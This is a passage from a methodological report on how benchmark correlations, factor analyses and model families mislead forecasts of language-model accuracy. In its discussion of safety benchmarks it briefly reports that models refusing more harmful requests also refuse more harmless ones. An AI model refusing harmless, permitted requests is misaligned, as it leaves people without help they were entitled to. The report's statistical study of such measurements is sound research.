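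Near-duplicate tests have the opposite effect and strengthen a single factor. Nine of the twelve tests in Ilić and Gignac's study come from one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Scores on its European and American history sections correlated at 0.97, and scores on three sets of general-knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accept that the similarity of their tests may have inflated the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues provide better evidence for a general factor because their ten benchmarks are more varied, ranging from science questions and programming to tasks that take a model many steps. Even the lowest loading, for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was 0.77.

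A few unusual models can create a factor. On the reasoning factor of Burnell and colleagues, two closely related models, both versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, scored 3.6 and 3.1, while the next model scored 1.0 and most of the others scored slightly below zero. Those two models account for about 78% of the variance in reasoning scores. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors and named one after truthfulness and instruction following. On that factor, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, so one model out of 60 accounts for almost half the variance. But when Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models, their factors changed little on average.

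The strength of the general factor also depends on the range of models. Correlations between benchmarks are high when some models are weak at everything and others are strong at everything. Krakauer split the models by release date and applied principal component analysis to four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among the last four, which include the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

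This is weak evidence for a decline. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so even with random scores the first component would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually far more. When Krakauer added the models one at a time and kept the older ones, the first component's share never fell below 90%. Part of that share comes from steady progress over time, since removing a linear trend in release date from the five-benchmark table lowers it from 90% to 77%. Haznitrama and colleagues found a share of 75% on newer benchmarks with many more models, which also gives little sign that the general factor has split into separate ones.

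The third choice is the rule for keeping factors. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same shape. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that explain more variance than a single benchmark does, up to a cumulative total of 85%. The first part of their rule is lenient, because with 60 models and 44 unrelated benchmarks, more than a dozen factors would pass it by chance. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which weighs how well the factors fit the data against how many there are.

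A strict rule can also keep too few factors. Parallel analysis gave Ilić and Gignac a single factor, but a model with only that factor fitted the correlations poorly, scoring 0.81 on a fit index where they required 0.95. Their planned model, with four separate abilities under the general factor, failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. They got an acceptable fit only after adding the knowledge factor and allowing three pairs of very similar tests to share extra variation. The three-factor model of Burnell and colleagues also fitted poorly, scoring 0.61 on the same index, though a second, Bayesian method found much the same factors.

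Several factors can coexist with a strong general dimension. The tests in the study by Burnell and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above a single component would account for at least 58% of the variance. Their three factors were also correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated and then applied varimax, a rotation that makes each factor depend strongly on a few tests. Varimax makes the factors easier to name but spreads any general factor across all eight, so their result provides little evidence for or against a general factor.

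For predicting accuracy, how much each factor adds matters more than how many factors there are. One dimension captures more than half of the variation in every study that reports enough to check, but it doesn't capture all of the variation in any of the studies.

### What is left after the first component

Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark table and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden, but the subtraction itself produces a negative average. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. When five equally variable quantities always add up to zero, their average correlation is exactly −0.25.

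The remaining correlation was 0.59 between two difficult tests, MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond, and 0.53 between two more routine ones, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and HumanEval (writing short programs). This suggests a second dimension that separates hard reasoning from routine execution, though 19 models are too few to be confident about it.

Epoch AI found a different second dimension in a larger table. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes its principal component analysis of the data behind its capability index, restricted to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. As in the index, Epoch AI kept each model's highest score. It converted the scores to log-odds and filled each empty cell with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models.

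The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and all its listed weights were positive. The second had positive weights for tasks where a model operates a computer, does office work or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights for two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The post first described this component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps also bad at mathematics. A colleague recognised this as a description of Claude. The five models scoring highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

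In a parallel analysis, this component was only about as large as the second component expected from random data, so Epoch AI calls its significance borderline. The method for filling in missing scores may also have helped create it. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, their scores fill its gaps, and the family looks more uniform than the real results justify. But random noise would be unlikely to put five models from one developer at the top and five from another at the bottom. Ho and colleagues also found Claude's strength in coding by a different method, and it appears in the separate software version of Epoch AI's index too.

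Claudiness is probably of little use for correcting forecasts about other developers' models, because the second component mostly contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI.

### One ability or many efforts

A general factor has at least two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

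Both explanations can produce the same score table, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish them. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a part shared by all benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, and the shared part has three times the variance of the specific part. Every pair of benchmarks then has a correlation of 0.75. The shared part could be an underlying ability, or it could be the size of the developer's budget, which pays for separate training data in mathematics, coding and every other area.

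If a developer spent its whole budget on coding, mathematics scores would rise in the deep case and stay flat in the contingent one. To find out which case holds, researchers need to compare models whose training they control, or at least know in detail.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people for over a century. Spearman thought of the general factor as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that a general factor also arises when tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Ilić and Gignac leave open the related question of whether their factor for language models reflects intelligence or achievement (skill acquired by training on similar material).

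The correlation between the general factor and model size does not settle the question either. Ilić and Gignac found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training. Zhu describes a 2026 analysis by Kearns in which a single factor also correlated with parameter count. If making a model larger improves many skills together, that supports the deep explanation. But developers who can afford larger models can usually also afford more and better training data, which could explain the correlation instead.

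Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic focused on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be wasteful if every skill improved together. However, Epoch AI accepts that training on such data might generalise widely.

It suggests that a better test would be a benchmark that measures something unusual and that developers have not trained for. If models' scores on such a benchmark still followed the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. This test is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

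Haznitrama and colleagues ran nearly this test with NeuroCognition, a benchmark that adapts three psychological tests for language models and gives them zero-shot. Across ten models, the overall score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. But the correlation was only 0.09 for the image version of Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL solved about 49% of these puzzles, and GPT-5 solved 28%.

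With ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7. Haznitrama and colleagues also switched off reasoning for two of the models on this test because those models used up their output limit. The result is a reason to doubt that the general factor covers visual puzzles, but it cannot settle the wider question.

If the deep explanation is right, a capability number should also predict accuracy on tasks that no developer has worked on. If the contingent explanation is right, the number may predict accuracy well for popular skills such as coding and mathematics but fail to predict it on a neglected task, even though existing benchmarks are highly correlated.

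### Using correlations to check what a benchmark measures

Correlations can also show that a benchmark measures something other than its name suggests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested safety benchmarks this way because they worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of twelve capability benchmarks, then correlated these scores with the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

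MT-Bench uses a language model to grade conversations, and researchers had treated it as a measure of alignment with human preferences. Its Spearman correlation with the capability score was 0.79. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.62. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other.

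That comparison overstates how closely MT-Bench is tied to capability relative to a typical capability benchmark. A combined score averages out the peculiarities of its twelve components, so a benchmark will tend to correlate better with it than with another single benchmark. A thirteenth capability benchmark that correlated at 0.675 with each of the twelve would correlate at about 0.81 with their combined score. MT-Bench is therefore about as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability benchmark, which is still enough to support Ren and colleagues' argument. Chatbot Arena is clearly less closely tied to capability.

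A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability adds little to a capability score. It is not necessarily useless, since more capable models may be safer in some respects. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation is not evidence that a benchmark is good or bad.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 benchmarks, all run zero-shot, and 53 models from 31 families. It used two standards from the social sciences. Convergent validity requires measures of the same concept to agree with each other, and discriminant validity requires them to agree less with measures of different concepts.

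They dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores hardly differed, and four more because of the prompt format. On these last four, models had to write their own answers in a form that a program could match exactly. The models' zero-shot rankings on them had a correlation of only 0.25 with published few-shot rankings, probably because solved examples show a model what form the answer should take. This figure is very rough because only three models could be compared, but it suggests that zero-shot accuracy on such tests partly measures whether a model guesses the expected format.

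Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the capability tests agreed well with each other, and reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks. Desai and colleagues confirmed this on single questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the Rasch model once with a shared capability number for each language model and once with a separate number for each benchmark. They then used each fit to predict a random 20% of the answers, which they had left out of the fitting.

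They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Using separate numbers raised the AUC by an average of 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Estimating "reasoning" and "knowledge" separately would therefore hardly improve forecasts on these tests.

The safety benchmarks were less uniform, and results on tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often differed from results on other tests of the same concept. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that scored well on one kind of test tended to score badly on the other. A single capability number cannot predict both results, and using separate numbers raised the AUC by 0.062 for these pairs, the largest gain for any two concepts.

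Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. For example, a model may be asked who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that this can't be determined. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Burnell and colleagues had already found that BBQ belonged with their reasoning factor. A model's reasoning scores are therefore a better starting point for predicting its BBQ accuracy than its scores on other bias benchmarks.

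How a benchmark is graded can affect its correlations with other benchmarks more than its subject does. When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks graded by a language model from the rest, a shared grading method predicted high correlations and a shared concept no longer did. Some of the eight factors that Maimon and colleagues call skills may therefore partly reflect how the tests were graded. They used a language model to grade all 19 of their text-generation tasks, and three of the factors consist mainly of generation tasks and three of classification tasks.

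The study by Desai and colleagues has better safeguards than most earlier studies. They calculated uncertainty by resampling whole model families, so that a large family would not count as many independent models, and they got similar results for models released before and after October 2024. However, they did not remove the general factor before comparing concepts, so they could have missed differences between reasoning and knowledge that are small compared with the gap between weak and strong models.

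Analyzing a single score table can reveal redundant benchmarks, misleading labels and the effects of grading, which helps a forecaster decide which scores to use. It gives only a rough idea of how accurate the forecasts would be. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 points, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Predicting scores from the factor would therefore leave a typical error of about 12 points, measured on the same scores used to estimate the factor.

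## How a high correlation can go with poor prediction

In Ilić and Gignac's data, predictions are typically off by about 12 points, even though the general factor has a seemingly strong correlation of about 0.81 with a typical test. A correlation ignores some kinds of error entirely, and its size depends on which models the researcher includes.

### Offset and stretch

Suppose a formula predicts accuracies of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% for four models, which then score 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation is exactly 1, but every prediction is 30 points too low. Predicting the mean score of 65% for every model would have given much smaller errors, so R² is −6.2 when it is defined by comparison with that baseline. An offset like this can arise when a researcher fits a formula to zero-shot scores and uses it to predict few-shot scores.

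*BER-PEF* (2026) gives a real example from another field, predicting people's movements. It compares several estimates of how predictable the movements are with how well prediction programs actually did. One estimate had a correlation of 0.96 with actual performance but missed it by 0.44 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too inaccurate to use. The best estimate had a correlation only slightly higher, 0.999, but its average miss was 0.01, which is small enough to make it usable.

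Predictions can also have the wrong spread. If the formula predicts 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% and the models score 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is again 1 and the point error is 15.

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result after shortening 15 benchmarks to about 35% of their questions. It compares rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.93 for the average over all the benchmarks. The average scores of the eleven main models on the full and short versions have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 but differ by 11 points on average. The strongest model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 69% to 92%, while the small Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 33% to 19%. A gap of 10 points between two models on the full benchmarks becomes about 19 points on the short ones, probably because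 the selection favours questions that strong models answer and weak ones miss.

To check for both problems, a researcher can fit a line to the results:

actual accuracy = a + b × predicted accuracy

A well-calibrated predictor has a = 0 and b = 1. The first example above has a = 30 and b = 1, and the second has a = −150 and b = 4. If other models' scores on the target test are available, a forecaster can use them to estimate a and b and correct the predictions. Without those scores, the forecaster can't make this correction, and the predictions can have a large offset even if they correlated perfectly with scores on other tests.

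*Refactor Analysis* (2026) recommends reporting separately how well predictions of single answers rank the results and how well the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Two predictors can rank right answers above wrong ones equally well even if one of them is badly overconfident.

The spacing between models can matter even when nobody is predicting an accuracy. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how fast the price of a given level of AI capability fell, using a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Six of the benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs of contamination, meaning models may have seen the questions in training. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, and the old and new scales had a correlation of 0.998. But when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, the estimated fall in price went from about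 59% a year to about 32%. The change was smaller, and not clearly different from zero, under the method Zhu had chosen in advance.

### The range of models

Suppose a predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points for every kind of model. Across a set of very weak and very strong models, its predictions have a standard deviation of 21 points, and their correlation with actual accuracy is 0.90. Among models of similar strength, its predictions have a standard deviation of only 7 points, and the correlation is 0.57. The correlation is lower because the models differ less in accuracy, while the errors are as large as before.

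In general, if the predictor's standard deviation shrinks to a fraction u of its original value, a correlation of r becomes

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 1/3, the formula gives 0.57. It assumes the same straight line and the same amount of scatter across the whole range. This assumption fails for benchmark scores near 0% and 100%, so the formula is only a rough guide there.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found that across more than 40 benchmarks, two benchmarks agreed less about models ranked next to each other than about the same number of models drawn at random. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks. A buyer choosing between the best current models therefore learns little from a correlation calculated over models of every size and age.

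A narrow range of scores can also hide a real relationship. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond across 34 models. It found no clear relationship among the five models from before 2025, whose SWE-bench scores ran only from 17% to 49%. However, five models are too few to reliably show a correlation of 0.72, even over a wide range.

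Perlitz and colleagues recommend reporting the agreement for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models as well as for the full set. For predictions of accuracy, the point error is more useful because widening the set of models doesn't by itself raise or lower it. The error can still differ between weak and strong models, so a forecaster who cares about strong models needs the error for those models alone.

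### Differences between families and within them

A correlation over all models combines the differences between families with the differences inside them. The two can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| | Predicted accuracy of five models | Actual accuracy of the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 26%, 28%, 30%, 32%, 34% | 34%, 32%, 30%, 28%, 26% |
| Family B | 46%, 48%, 50%, 52%, 54% | 54%, 52%, 50%, 48%, 46% |
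| Family C | 66%, 68%, 70%, 72%, 74% | 74%, 72%, 70%, 68%, 66% |

The correlation is 0.94 over all 15 models but −1 within each family, so a developer who used the predictor to choose between two versions of a model would always choose the worse one. The predictor's point error is 4.8, twice the 2.4 we would get by using only each model's family and predicting the family average for every member.

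This kind of reversal, called Simpson's paradox, occurs in real data. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether a measure of similarity between languages predicts how well a model trained on one African language recognises names in another. The correlation was −0.18 across all 396 results from three language models, but 0.60, 0.37 and 0.51 within the individual models. The overall correlation was negative because the model with the highest similarity values was the worst at the task.

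*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), another study of African languages, reports a possible measure of question difficulty whose correlation with the outcome fell from 0.30 to 0.06 after controlling for language. With the same control, a second measure's correlation went from −0.01 to −0.13. A researcher who picked measures by their overall correlation would have kept the first and discarded the second.

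Pooling models from different developers can also weaken a correlation between benchmarks. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* found a correlation above 0.87 for each developer with at least four models, compared with 0.72 across all models. This could happen if developers differ in how much they emphasise coding relative to science. But a correlation of 0.87 from four models is compatible with almost any true value, so the comparison is weak evidence.

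To remove the effect of differences between families, a researcher can subtract each family's average from both the predictions and the actual scores, then correlate what remains. The researcher should also compare the predictor with the family average, as in the example. No such average exists for a family that nobody has tested, and the only way to estimate how well the predictor will do there is to test it on whole families left out of the fitting. Release date can inflate the correlation in the same way as family, since newer models tend to score higher on almost everything.

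### Fifty models can count as fourteen

Treating related models as independent also makes an estimate look more certain than it is. If five versions of one model all do better than predicted, their shared training may explain all five errors.

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the members of a family are. It is the share of the variation in scores that lies between families, so at 0.8 only 20% of the variation is between models of the same family. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction for an average, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. With families of equal size, the variance of the average is larger than for independent models by a factor of

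1 + (family size − 1) × intraclass correlation

For a correlation between two measures, the corresponding factor uses the product of their intraclass correlations. If 50 models come from ten families of five, and both measures have an intraclass correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.56. The 50 models then provide roughly as much information about the correlation as 50 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 14 independent models.

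Fisher's method is the usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation. It converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3), computes the interval for z, and converts the ends back to correlations. For an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval is 0.67 to 0.88 with 50 independent models and 0.47 to 0.93 with 14.

This calculation is an approximation that assumes families of equal size, a fairly large sample, and two measures that are as strongly related within families as between them. The three families in the table above do not meet the last assumption at all. Real families also differ in size, and a few large ones can reduce the effective number further.

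#### Do related models really make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. This excludes the agreement that two accurate models would show just by being right on most questions.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
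|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice among wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if they share a base architecture | 7.6 points | Not available |

The increases come from a regression that also accounts for the models' accuracy. Models with the same developer or base architecture share more mistakes, which supports treating model families as clusters.

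The clusters don't account for all of the agreement between models' errors. On Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models do. Sharing a developer raises agreement by much less. Models can also be connected in ways that their family labels don't show. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

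*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports similar evidence from nine models in seven families. Each model judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By Kish's formula, the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

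Newer models also resemble their relatives, but only moderately. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared how often 105 models gave the same uncommon one-word answers. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the set, 56 were most similar to a relative. About 43 would be expected if relatives were no more alike than other models.

All these studies concern answers to single questions. The number of independent models in a test of an accuracy predictor depends on how closely the prediction errors for whole benchmarks agree, and they could agree more or less closely than the answers to single questions do. The numbers 2.2 and 14 therefore don't apply to other studies, and researchers need to estimate the clustering in their own data.

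The simplest remedy is to use one data point per family. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) does this with two measures of how models behave in debates, and reports a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between them across the averages of seven families. The correlation stayed at or above 0.83 when any one family was dropped, and it changed little when the models were grouped differently. These checks suggest that the result doesn't depend on any single family, but with only seven points the 95% interval still runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.98.

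Desai and colleagues used another remedy. They resampled whole families thousands of times to see how much the result varied, which keeps the relationships inside families intact. When the data are pairs of models, as in studies of shared errors, each model appears in many pairs, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) resamples models instead of pairs.

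### Small samples

Even independent models give wide intervals when there are few of them. These are the 95% intervals, again from Fisher's method, around an observed correlation of 0.8:

| Independent models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.49 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested eight models on whether their stated confidence matches their accuracy and whether they can spot errors in other people's reasoning. The average score on these tasks had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with published MMLU scores. The 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.93, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a nearly perfect one. Oliveira therefore does not claim that the scores are related to outside benchmarks.

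The true uncertainty is probably even larger, because Oliveira counts about five separate lines of training among the eight models. Five independent models would give an interval of −0.55 to 0.97.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, preferably more, chosen at random from the full range. They found that Kendall's τ between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they used. Even with ten models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.95. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) used fifteen models and puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. It acknowledges that fifteen models are enough only to tell strong agreement from little or none.

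The usual cut-offs for "high" agreement don't help either. Some researchers require a correlation of 0.7 and others 0.8, often regardless of which correlation measure they use. Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than Kendall's τ on the same data, so the same pair of benchmarks can meet a cut-off with one measure and miss it with the other.

The reliability of a correlation depends on the number of cases in the target test as well as the number of models. *RehearsalBench* (2026) measures how well models forecast the effects of changes in organisations. Its ranking of twelve models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. Resampling the real changes gave a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73. The resampling kept the models and their benchmark scores fixed, so the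 interval would be wider if it also included the uncertainty from those.

*RehearsalBench* also compares its ranking with simpler predictors. Its ranking identified the better forecaster of real changes in 89% of model pairs, compared with 67% for ranking by price, 60% for ranking by position on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and 50% expected by chance. Such a comparison is easier to interpret than a correlation alone because it shows how much the benchmark adds to freely available information.

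### An index that contains its target

Epoch AI's capability index correlates strongly with nearly all of its benchmarks, which Epoch AI says is expected because the index is calculated from them.

A benchmark correlates with an index partly because the index includes it. If an index is the average of four uncorrelated benchmarks with equal variance, each benchmark still has a correlation of 0.5 with the index, because it makes up a quarter of it. If the benchmarks instead have correlations of 0.5 with each other, each has a correlation of 0.79 with the full index but only 0.61 with the average of the other three. Only the lower correlation measures how well the other benchmarks predict one whose score is missing.

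With dozens of benchmarks, the overlap should be small for a model tested on most of them. But Epoch AI's index requires only four usable scores per model, and a single benchmark can still be a large part of the evidence for a model with so few.

Two indices can also correlate partly because they share data. Zhu's capability scale in the price study has a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index over 504 models, but the benchmark scores behind Zhu's scale come from Epoch AI's own database. The scale's correlation with LMArena's ranking, which is based on people's votes, was 0.70 over 69 models. The shared data may not account for the whole gap, since the different sets of models could explain part of it. Zhu also fitted separate capability estimates to the individual questions of five benchmarks. Their median rank correlation with the main scale was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles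 was only 0.10.

Filling in missing scores creates a less visible form of overlap. Oliveira compared the confidence tests with four benchmarks besides MMLU, but had to estimate the scores of two to four of the eight models from their family and general capability. Such estimates make capable models look good on every benchmark, which raises the correlations. Oliveira therefore treats the results for these four benchmarks as preliminary.

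The solution is to remove the target benchmark before doing anything else. The researcher recalculates the index without it or its near-duplicates, and fills in missing scores without using the target's scores.

### Choosing the best of many predictors

If a researcher tries many predictors and reports the best one, that predictor will look better than it is. With 15 models and 40 predictors unrelated to the target, there is about a 70% chance that at least one predictor has a correlation above 0.5. The best typically has a correlation of about 0.55.

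The risk is greatest when there are more predictors than models. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared 160 benchmark scores with people's judgements of four models, all from the Llama 2 chat family. The benchmarks used their standard setups, some with solved examples in the prompt. Most of the benchmarks correlated highly with the human judgements. The researchers also fitted a linear formula to each set of three models and used it to predict the human judgements of the fourth. The predictions were generally close.

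With four models, even unrelated measures often correlate highly. If the scores are normally distributed, every correlation between unrelated measures from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so one unrelated benchmark in ten would have a correlation above 0.8 by chance. The four models also differ mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so any two measures that improve with size will be correlated. Schaeffer and colleagues report that three dimensions account for the whole pattern of correlations, but four models cannot produce more than three. They warn against reading too much into results from so few models, and the study gives little reason to expect the same formula to work for another model family.

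Choosing a predictor on one set of models and testing it on another helps avoid overestimating its accuracy. When data are scarce, nested cross-validation does this repeatedly. An inner round chooses the settings, and an outer round tests the choice on models that the inner round never used. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* uses five parts in each round. Zhu also repeated the main comparison after merging different settings of the same model, which reduced 96 configurations to 89 distinct models and hardly changed the result.

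Selection can also happen before the researcher sees any data. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite Meta, which privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a public ranking platform before a release and then published the best. If a developer tests ten equally good versions on a benchmark with a standard error of 3.5 points, and their random errors are independent, the best score will be about 5 points too high on average. A forecaster who uses that score to predict accuracy elsewhere will probably predict too high a value.

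Versions of one model share many of their errors, which reduces the inflation. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related versions have the same effect as 5 to 19 independent tries. Outsiders can't apply an exact correction because they don't know how many versions the developer tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen instead calculate how many hidden tries a published lead could survive for each assumed level of similarity.

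### Noise and saturation

Random noise in scores usually lowers a correlation. If two tests measure abilities with a true correlation of 0.9, the expected correlation between the scores is

0.9 × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. On a test with a standard error of 3.5 points, models whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points give a reliability of 0.97. If both tests are like this, the observed correlation is about 0.87. Among strong models whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability is 0.67 and the observed correlation is about 0.60.

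A low correlation among the best models may reflect noisy tests more than real differences in their strengths. Yang and Chen ranked 395 models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard by their average score on its six benchmarks. Of the 394 gaps between adjacent models, 391 were too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming no hidden selection.

Running a test several times reduces the noise from random variation in the answers, and adding questions also reduces the noise from the choice of questions. A forecaster can also pull unreliable capability estimates towards the average. In one of Zhu's methods, an estimate keeps this share of its distance from the average of models that appeared in the same month:

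variance of true capability ÷ (variance of true capability + squared standard error)

With Zhu's variance of 0.275, a model with a typical standard error of 0.135 keeps 94% of the distance. A model with a standard error of 1 keeps only 22%, because most of its apparent difference from other models is probably noise.

Noise matters more when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that most models score close to the maximum. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, moving from 4 to 5 units above a benchmark's difficulty raises accuracy only from 98.2% to 99.3%. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error at that level is about 1 point, nearly as large as the gain.

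Saturated benchmarks can still correlate very highly. Suppose nine models score around 97% on two tests, with differences of about a point due only to noise, and a tenth model scores 67% on both. The Pearson correlation is about 0.99, and it comes entirely from the tenth model. The Spearman correlation would be about 0.27 on average, so a large gap between the two measures is a warning sign, and a scatter plot would show the problem immediately.

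Qian and colleagues propose a discriminability score to find benchmarks that no longer separate models. It is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2 points. It is 0.11 for ARC, a test of school science questions, 0.16 for MATH-500, and 0.74 for AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics test. But dividing by the average favours hard tests. A standard deviation of 10 points counts four times as much when the average is 20% as when it is 80%. Comparing the spread of the scores with their standard error is better for forecasting.

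### What a validation report should state

Few papers give enough information to check for these problems. Bean and colleagues, whose review of 445 benchmarks Zhu cites in *One Capability or Many?*, found that only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. A report on how well a predictor works should state:

- the prompt setting, reasoning effort and harness behind both the predictor and the target scores
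- the number of models and families, and the range of accuracy they cover
- which models, benchmarks or families the researchers held out, and whether any step of the fitting used them
- the point error and the average signed error, next to any correlation
- the error of a simple rival, such as the family average or a single existing benchmark
- the results inside families and among the strongest models
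- a 95% interval that treats related models as related
- how many predictors the researchers tried, and whether any of them share data with the target
- the standard error of the target scores, which limits how accurate any predictor can appear

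## Tests on benchmarks left out of the fit

One of the first large tests of this kind used BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks contributed by many researchers. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) gathered 56,143 results from it, covering 313 tasks and 51 models from six families. They used a predictor to estimate each score from the model's family, its number of parameters, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt, which ranged from zero to five.

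The easiest version of the test hid single results at random. The predictor often had the same model's scores on the same task with one example and with three, and only had to fill in the score for two. The best predictors had an R² above 0.95 and a root mean squared error below 5 points. The hardest version hid every result that paired a selected model family with a selected task. R² fell to 0.86, so the unexplained share of the variance rose from about 5% to 14%.

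Even the hardest version is the weaker kind of unseen-benchmark test, because the training data still included other model families' results on the held-out tasks. Pooling all the tasks probably also raises the R², as it did in the Rosetta Stone paper.

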